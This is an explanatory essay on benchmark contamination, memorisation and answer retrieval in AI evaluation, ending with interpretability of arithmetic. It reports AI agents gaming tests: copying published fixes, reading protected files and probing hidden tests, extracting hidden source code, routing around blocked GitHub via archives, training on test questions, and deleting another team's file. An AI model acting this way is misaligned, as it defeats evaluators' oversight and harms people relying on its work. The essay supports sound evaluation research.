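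Given the first 60% of each problem, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the 100 problems in a set released after Qwen2.5. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a similar contrast between old and new problems in the later Qwen3 models.

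The result of this test depends on where the tester cuts the question. The 2025 AIME contest took place after both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were released. Yet when Wu and colleagues supplied the first 80% of each problem, Llama completed 3 of the 30 exactly and the Qwen mathematics model completed 5, presumably because the last few words of a problem are often predictable. When they supplied 60%, neither model completed any.

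The discovery also helped to explain why other researchers had been able to raise Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 by training it with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains on them. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly made the model better at retrieving answers it had already memorised. But Qwen2.5 also learned more than Llama from the correct rewards, which suggests that it was stronger at mathematics even though its MATH-500 score was contaminated.

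*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter version of the test, in which the model sees no part of any question it might recite. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, including the official solutions and, in one case, the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

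Even this test gives false alarms. The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "easier" and "harder", and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it. All four models produced between 12% and 15% of its items, including the two that recited almost nothing from most other benchmarks.

To estimate how much the leaks mattered, the researchers marked every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This method amounts to setting m to zero in the formula, so the model gets no credit even for recited questions it could have answered without the leak.

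The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between the questions ERNIE recited and those it didn't. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, it recited 80.1% of the questions, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when the recited questions were marked wrong. So it got about 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it recited 85% of the questions and got about 97% of the others right. Either ERNIE could have answered most of these questions without training on them, or it had also trained on the ones it didn't recite. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so although recitation is excellent evidence of a leak, it is a poor guide to how much the leak raised the score.

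### New tests and altered ones

The most direct way to measure the inflation is to write new questions of the same difficulty and find g. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, without help from any language model.

Most of the work went into matching the difficulty of the old problems. The new ones needed about as many steps and had answers of about the same size. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release each did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

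The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them, so it hadn't just memorised answers.

The leading models may have seen some of the test questions but been able to solve new ones just as well. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely than the alternative, that the developers were more careful to remove test questions from the training data, because Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral without a drop, and the company would hardly have cleaned the data for one model only. The formula also supports their explanation. If a model gets 95% of unseen questions right, seeing 30% of the test can't raise its score by more than 1.5 points. We would therefore expect a small drop from a strong model on an easy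 test, whether or not the test leaked.

Altering the old questions takes less work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, though for some the drop was negligible. The researchers suggested that contamination could be one reason, and argued more broadly that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

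Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The original comparison used 100 questions, and fifty versions of one question provide much less information than fifty separate questions. They also found that the altered questions contained larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers similar. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Some of the models may therefore have scored lower because they were worse at arithmetic with big numbers, rather than because they had seen the test.

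The same doubt applies to a recent result for coding agents. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models may have scored lower only because the altered tasks were harder.

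More specific evidence about Kimi comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges. It stated hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, who first reported this behaviour, also found that the model kept following a remembered rule after they changed the task to contradict it, which a harder task wouldn't explain.

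Researchers can also test a model only on questions published after its release, as Wu and colleagues did. This rules out copies of the exact questions, but new contest problems often resemble old ones. One year's contest may also be harder than another's, and an AIME contest has only 30 problems across its two versions, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points. If testers use the end date of the training data instead of the release date, they also have to trust the developer's account of when training stopped.

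### Remembering the bug

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects, so contamination was likely. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the benchmark's tasks. On similar tasks from seven popular projects that the benchmark doesn't use, Liang and colleagues report a maximum of 53%, though their chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

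A programmer who knows Django well could also guess which file handles usernames. To separate knowledge of a project from memory of a task, Liang and colleagues collected newer bug reports from the benchmark's own projects, and o3 identified the right file for 59% of them, 17 points below its score on the Verified tasks. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the file easier to identify. On a sample of older tasks outside the Verified set, o3 got 69%. It is therefore fairer to compare 59% with 69%, though even that difference could reflect better knowledge of the older code.

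They also gave models the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one piece of the official fix in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be short changes that many programmers would write the same way.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining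 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500.

Memorisation helps more when the tests are faulty. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixed the problem perfectly but chose another name would fail, while a model that has memorised the official fix will use the expected name and pass. Another Django task requires a setting called "edit_only". While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this setting in about version 4.1, and wrote that hidden tests would probably check for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

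These faults make very high scores suspicious. A model that passed all of the other 418 tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, a score reported for this benchmark in 2026, it would also have to pass about 51 of the faulty ones. A model might pass a few by guessing the expected name, and OpenAI describes some as extremely difficult rather than impossible, but lucky guesses probably don't account for all 51.

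To check for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to try different prompts. A judging model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the fix itself. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so nobody can put a value of c into the formula. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases.

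### Exposure can be forgotten

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't prove that the question affected the score. Bordt and colleagues showed that a model can forget questions, even ones it has seen many times.

Bordt and colleagues measured training in units of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the amount that an influential 2022 study recommended. Most recent models train on far more. They inserted the test questions into the second unit of a small model's training and then continued with clean text. After one more unit, the model still did better on the questions it had seen. After five, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

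They also tested OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data. Inserting four copies of each question partway through its training raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued for 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The gain was no longer significant on two of the four benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two.

The forgetting depended on training with new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it kept some of the advantage from having seen the questions. Questions also had more effect when they were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated at the end. A popular benchmark that appears on hundreds of websites is likely to be spread out. Developers may also add test-like material near the end of training, when the model has little time left to forget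 it.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed the forgetting in another experiment. A small effect remained for questions inserted 144 times, but the researchers suspect that this group of questions was easier. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives contrary evidence. Its models had to write full solutions to mathematics problems. A single copy of the test in the training data reduced their prediction error on the test below the estimated minimum for a model without contamination. However, these models were small, and a lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

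ERNIE's recitations show that large commercial models do not always forget, but the research on forgetting is still a good reason not to lower a score just because a search finds some of the questions in the training data.

### Practice on the same kind of task

A model that has never seen a test's questions may still have trained on many more questions like them than other models have. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper. They didn't consider it cheating, but they argued that it makes comparisons between models unfair. They also argued that banning it would be hopeless, because nobody can say exactly which training data counts as practice for a test.

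One proposal is to give every model the same practice before the test. On MMLU and GSM8K, newer models had been beating older ones trained with the same amount of computing. When researchers trained all the models on the same relevant examples before testing them, most of this advantage disappeared. The newer models seem to have been better prepared for these kinds of questions, rather than better in general.

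This procedure is useful for finding out which model has learned more from its general training, but a customer will use the model as it is. Practice that makes a model better at new questions is a real improvement, even if the developer did it to raise a score.

### When only memory will do

Irregular past tenses can only be memorised, and in 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that classifiers face a similar problem. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare cases, such as a bird species that appears in a single training photograph. A learner can't tell from one example whether it represents a real group or is a mistake. If it ignores all such examples, it will misclassify the next bird of that species. Feldman showed that when rare groups make up enough of the data, a learner has to memorise their labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on new cases.

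This is a good defence of memory in general, but it doesn't excuse a leaked test. A memorised photograph of a bird is useful because it helps with other photographs of the same species, while a memorised answer to a test question may help only with that question.

Cheating and learning can be hard to tell apart on factual questions. A model that learned the boiling point of ethanol from a leaked test knows the same fact as one that learned it from a chemistry book, and a test of knowledge is meant to reward recall. But the score is also meant to indicate how well a model knows thousands of facts that the test left out, and a model that learned only the tested facts will know fewer of the others than its score suggests.

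Remembering a fact is also different from remembering the sentence it came in. Xu and colleagues, who regard contamination as an unavoidable part of learning, want to measure this difference instead of trying to remove every leaked question. They have a language model reduce each question to its subject, the property it asks for and any necessary context. A model that knows the fact should still be able to answer, while one that has only memorised the original wording should find it much harder.

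Reddy and Karmakar tried something similar with about 100 MMLU questions, replacing names with descriptions. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and in law it fell by about 20 points. But each subject had only about 17 questions, and describing a thing instead of naming it can make a question harder for anyone. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 9 points higher on simple paraphrases than on the originals. Memorising the originals would hardly explain that gain, which suggests that chance or GPT-4o's own wording affected the results.

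## Does looking up the answer during the test count?

A model doesn't need to remember an answer if it can find it during the test. Many benchmarks now test agents, which are models that can run commands, read files and often search the web. SWE-bench Pro, for example, has 731 public tasks taken from the history of real software projects. Programmers have already completed these tasks, so the official solutions may be online or among the files that come with the tasks.

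Retrieval can help a model even when its training data can't contain the answer. Suppose programmers fix a bug in June, and a model whose training ended in January attempts the same bug in July. The model can't have memorised the fix, but it can look the fix up if it has web access. New tasks therefore prevent memorisation but not retrieval. Cutting off web access, in turn, doesn't stop a model from using fixes it has memorised.

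Sometimes the first sign of retrieval is a score that seems too good. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it above much larger models at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The model had been reading the projects' version histories, which still contained the later fixes. When the team removed the fixes, agents looked for the projects on GitHub, where most open-source software is published. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and other published copies of the software, sometimes without success.

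### Cursor's audit

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured how much retrieval adds to a score. The audit comes from Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, and has its own benchmark, so it has an interest in how people judge rival models and public tests. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of the models audited.

Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. The auditor saw the task and a full record of Opus's actions, but not the result, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

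Cursor then reran the benchmark after removing the history and blocking network access, except for downloads of the software packages that projects depend on. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 lost much less than 63% of its score when it had nothing to look up. If it retrieved 63% of its successes, it had worked out the fix for only about 32% of all the tasks, yet it solved 73% without lookups. Assuming that it solved the same 32% again, it also solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. So it could have produced most of those fixes without looking them up. The 73% may include some fixes it had memorised, and some of the drop may come from losing documentation and other ordinary help from the web.

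Cursor published more results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. The table gives each model's results at the highest setting listed.

| Model | With history and web | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
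| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Without access to the fixes, Opus 4.6 rises from last to third among these six, and Composer falls from third to last. Rewording the questions in other benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking, but here the ranking depends on which models looked things up.

Tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also suggest that older models gained little from retrieval. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports results with the projects' histories hidden and GitHub blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with 51.6%. This is weaker evidence than Cursor's because CAIS and Anthropic used different harnesses, and the harness can affect scores more than retrieval does. In the CAIS tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a plain command line and 50.7% with OpenAI's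 own coding tool.

### The corrected scores

In a September 2026 paper, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng, Shang and colleagues also repaired 102 faulty tasks. They tested seven models in the original environment, then with the answers sealed off, and then with the tasks repaired as well. Vaughan's summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives the scores of two of the models.

| Model | Original | Sealed | Sealed and repaired |
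|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 78.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 49.1% | 49.9% |

GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 29 points to less than 10. In the original environment, GLM had opened leftover answer files on 103 tasks and found answers on code-hosting sites on 49. Its developer, Z.ai, had reported that the model learned to read protected files and probe hidden tests while training on rewards. Z.ai added a filter and a judging model to suppress this behaviour, but evidently didn't eliminate it. DeepSeek had the same opportunities and gained almost nothing from them, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's score would be a mistake.

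### Faulty tests reward copying

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified found contamination and faulty tests, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit that led the company to withdraw the recommendation. By then, the best models' scores on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher, helped by AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of them to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

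Many of the broken tasks can fail correct work because their tests require details that the instructions leave out or contradict. Others have weak tests that let incomplete work pass. Suppose a task asks for a calendar that handles repeating events, including when the clocks change, but the tests cover only a weekly meeting in June. A model that ignores the clock change will pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI says these problems arise because programmers wrote the descriptions and tests for each other, often during long discussions, and wrote many of the tests to check one particular change.

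A retrieved fix, like a memorised one, passes even tests so strict that they reject other correct solutions. Leaving out the tasks with weak tests, both reviews imply that about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks might reject a correct solution. A model that failed all of those tasks and solved everything else would score about 76%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could look up fixes and 73.0% when it couldn't. Some of that 14-point drop may therefore be due to overly strict tests rather than a lack of skill.

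The repaired version of the benchmark probably still has many of these faults. Zheng, Shang and colleagues began with 119 reported problems and corrected 102 tasks (14% of the total), but OpenAI's engineers judged more than twice as many to be broken.

### Failure, success or neither?

An evaluator who catches an agent looking up an answer has to decide how to score the run. An agent might solve 60 out of 100 tasks properly, fail 15 and copy the answers to the other 25. It would score 60% if the copied answers count as failures, 85% if they count as successes, and 80% (60 out of 75) if the evaluator leaves those runs out.

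METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that how it counted cheating could greatly change a result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

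| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The longest tasks strongly affect the estimate, and excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore mostly extrapolation. METR relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

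Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to discourage it, but it can badly underestimate what a model can do. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-bench Pro, less than half of what it achieved when it had nothing to look up. Counting the copied fixes as successes gives 87.1%, which is too high as a measure of how it does on unsolved bugs. Excluding the tasks with copied fixes can also skew the score, because if agents mostly look up the answers to hard tasks, the remaining tasks will be easier than the original set.

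Repeating the test with the answers blocked shows how the model does without them, so nobody has to guess. Cursor published both scores, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose. Running the test twice costs more, and blocking the answers isn't possible for every benchmark because some tasks need the web.

Rewording the instructions can also change how often agents cheat. Cursor found more cheating attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Poolside added an instruction not to copy online solutions or fixes from the project's history, which reduced the cheating but didn't end it.

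### Current cheating rates

The newest OpenAI models cheat much less in a different set of tests. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that the seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

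Gray Swan's definition of cheating is much broader than answer retrieval, and includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A cheating rate of 0.8% is therefore good evidence that a model behaves well on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't measure how much of a SWE-bench Pro score came from copied fixes.

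Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's results suggest that they do, at least among the Claude models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability tests, but CyberScoop says the institute found no link between cheating and capability. The researchers attribute the differences to how developers train their models. Gray Swan's very low cheating rates for GPT-6.2 also suggest that highly capable models don't necessarily cheat often.

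### Isn't looking things up part of the job?

Programmers look things up all the time. Suppose a company uses an old version of a database program and runs into a bug that the latest version fixes. A good engineer would find the published fix and adapt it. An engineer or agent that spent two days working out a fix from scratch would be wasting the company's money.

Banning the web would also make a test less like real work. Adams and colleagues point out that agents have good reasons to use GitHub, such as reading the source code of software a project depends on. In one graphics task they describe, an agent found a small, well-known program on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly. They don't think this can be dismissed as cheating, because a good engineer also has to recognise when a new problem resembles one someone has already solved.

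The other side's best argument is that most bugs in a company's private code have no published fix, so an agent that succeeds only by finding such fixes has a specific ability, not the generic one that a coding score suggests. Suppose one in ten of a company's bugs had a published fix and the bugs were otherwise like the benchmark's. Cursor's figures would then suggest a success rate for Opus 4.8 of 0.1 × 87.1 + 0.9 × 73.0, or 74.4%, which is much closer to the sealed score of 73.0% than to the open score of 87.1%.

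Looking up a correct answer can also defeat the purpose of a task. One task in Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, asks an agent to work out a player's moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork*. GPT-5.4 searched the web for a written record of the moves. Such a record would satisfy a fan who wanted the moves, but it would give a tester no evidence that the agent can extract information from a video. The tester can't simply block the web, because the agent has to download the video.

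People on both sides sometimes argue about whether the agent broke a rule. The answer matters a great deal for trust, since an agent that ignores an instruction in a test may ignore one at work, but it doesn't settle what the score means. The US standards agency NIST says the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended or understood. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they disadvantage models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

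### An open-book exam

Open-book exams show why we need to distinguish what a test allows from what its score means. A student who uses the textbook in such an exam isn't cheating, and taking the book away would make the exam partly a test of memory. This supports the argument for letting agents keep their tools.

Suppose the teacher carelessly sets a question that the textbook uses as a worked example. A student who copies the example has broken no rule and deserves the marks. But the teacher has learned only that the student can look up an answer, not that the student can solve such problems. Likewise, an agent that finds a published fix when nobody has told it not to deserves its score, but the score doesn't show that it could have solved the problem itself.

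Conversely, a student who secretly checks a formula on a banned phone has cheated, even if the same formula is in the permitted book. The teacher may reasonably give no marks, but the answer is still decent evidence that the student can apply the formula. The zero would be a punishment, and anyone who later read it as a measurement would underestimate the student, just as METR's usual rule would underestimate Opus 4.8.

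Teachers who set open-book exams normally avoid the problem by writing questions that the book doesn't answer. For coding benchmarks, this means tasks whose solutions nobody has published. Cursor prefers private projects so that agents can use the web as they would at work. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models.

### Copying a stronger model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark where it is harder to say what counts as the answer. Each agent gets a small language model that has had only its first, general stage of training. The agent has ten hours on one powerful chip to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark, such as a mathematics or programming test. It can search the web and use almost any method, but it mustn't train on the test questions or hand in a different model.

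A judging model checks for violations, and a run that breaks these rules gets the small model's score from before any training. In the first results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The small models started at 7.5%, and the versions their developers had finished training averaged 51.1%.

Some agents plainly retrieved the answers. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of a science test, repeated ten times. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 handed in a model that the developer had already finished training. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on a file labelled "train" that contained the test questions. That may have been an honest mistake, but that doesn't make the score a better measure of the agent's skill.

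Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such opportunities, since Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second, with 21.6%, and had no violations.

Agents can also score well through distillation, which the rules allow. They train the small model on step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, many of which are available online. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that this is the most promising strategy under the benchmark's limits. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the two highest scorers when the essay appeared, used it in most of their runs. shash42 considers it a shortcut because people read the benchmark as a measure of progress towards self-improving AI, and a developer trying to improve the world's best model has no stronger model to copy.

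On the other hand, distillation is a normal part of the job. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Google used it for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek used it to make small models that reason. Rank and colleagues expected that agents would probably need distillation or other advanced methods to match the developers' versions. Finding suitable data, preparing it and finishing training in time also take some skill. Not every agent managed even basic training. Qwen3 Max had the same ten hours and ended with an average of 7.4%, slightly lower than if it had done no training.

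A high score is good evidence that an agent can train a small model when stronger ones exist, as they do for most companies that train small models. It is much weaker evidence that AI could improve the best models without help.

shash42 goes further and says that a benchmark really measures "the simplest way to improve scores on it". This is a useful warning to designers, but it is too strong as a general rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro and hardly benefited from doing so, so its score depended mostly on something else. To find out how much PostTrainBench scores depend on copying, its designers could block access to stronger models' solutions and run the agents again. If the scores barely fell, the objection would lose most of its force.

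## Can we tell which route a model used by looking inside it?

An agent that copies a published fix leaves a record of the pages it opened, but when a model answers "36 + 59 =" with "95" straight from its parameters, a tester can't tell from the output whether it recalled the sum or worked it out. However, anyone with a copy of the model can read every number it computes on the way to the answer, change some of them and see what happens. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, and their clearest results have been in arithmetic.

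### How researchers trace an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words and numbers, and thousands of neurons, which transform the information at each one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts that matter for arithmetic. They gave models pairs of problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17, saved one part's activity during the second problem, and inserted it while the model was doing the first. If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the answer depended on that part.

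The researchers then work out what the part seems to do, predict what will happen without it, and switch it off. They need this last step because a model can contain information that it never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

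### From memorising to computing

The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 9 = 5, because the hand goes past 12 and starts again.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of a table of such sums, or of similar operations, and tested them on the rest. Each number was only a symbol to the network, so the task was a little like filling in a Sudoku. In one run, on division with 97 numbers, the network was nearly perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps but took almost a million to do as well on the others. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". With one complicated formula, the networks never generalised in the training time allowed, even when they had 95% of the table, and so ended up like System A, the program that has stored only the sums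 on its test.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They used a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, on which 100 + 50 = 37, and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network used this method:

1. It represents each number as an angle on a dial.
2. It combines the angles for a and b into the angle for a + b. Going past a full turn takes off 113 automatically.
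3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for a step of 1. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

For the second step, the network uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

If the dial turned once every 113 numbers, an answer off by 1 would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's score of 1. The network instead combined five faster dials, which turn 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn for each step of 1. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

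Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five dials made the network's errors much worse. Removing everything except the five dials reduced its loss, the usual measure of training error, by 70%.

They then applied similar checks to the network at earlier points in its training. "Restricted loss" is the network's error when it can use only the five dials, so it falls as the general method develops. "Excluded loss" is the network's error on the training sums when it can't use the dials, so it stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the dials. They used the two measures to identify three phases of training.

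| Passes through the training data | What the network was doing | Training sums | Other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorising answers | Soon perfect | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Building the general method | Perfect | Poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Dropping the memorised answers | Perfect | Rising to nearly 100% |

It dropped the memorised answers because training penalised large parameters, and the general method needed smaller ones.

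The network would have scored 100% on a benchmark made of its training sums almost from the start, and the score would have stayed there when the network changed route. By the end, it was computing the answers even though it had seen every question in training.

In the second phase, testing the network on new sums would have suggested that it had only memorised, so Millière and Rathkopf count this as a case of hidden competence. Their description seems right for the general method, but the whole network would still have got those sums wrong. Nanda and colleagues also knew which five dials to look for only because they had already analysed the finished network.

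Another network may do the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism.

### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers have found less tidy mechanisms inside them. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for most of the arithmetic. Each neuron tended to respond to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range slightly more likely. The subtraction 226 − 68 fits this pattern and several others, such as having an even first number, and the small effects of the matching neurons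 add up to favour 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a "bag of heuristics". They admit that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and that the model's processing may be organised differently.

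Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method, even though two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were also in the earlier study. The models represented the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59, a model would turn each circle by both amounts. On the circle of ten, 6 plus 9 gives 15, which is the same position as 5, and the circle of two shows that the sum is odd. This is much like the dial method in the small networks.

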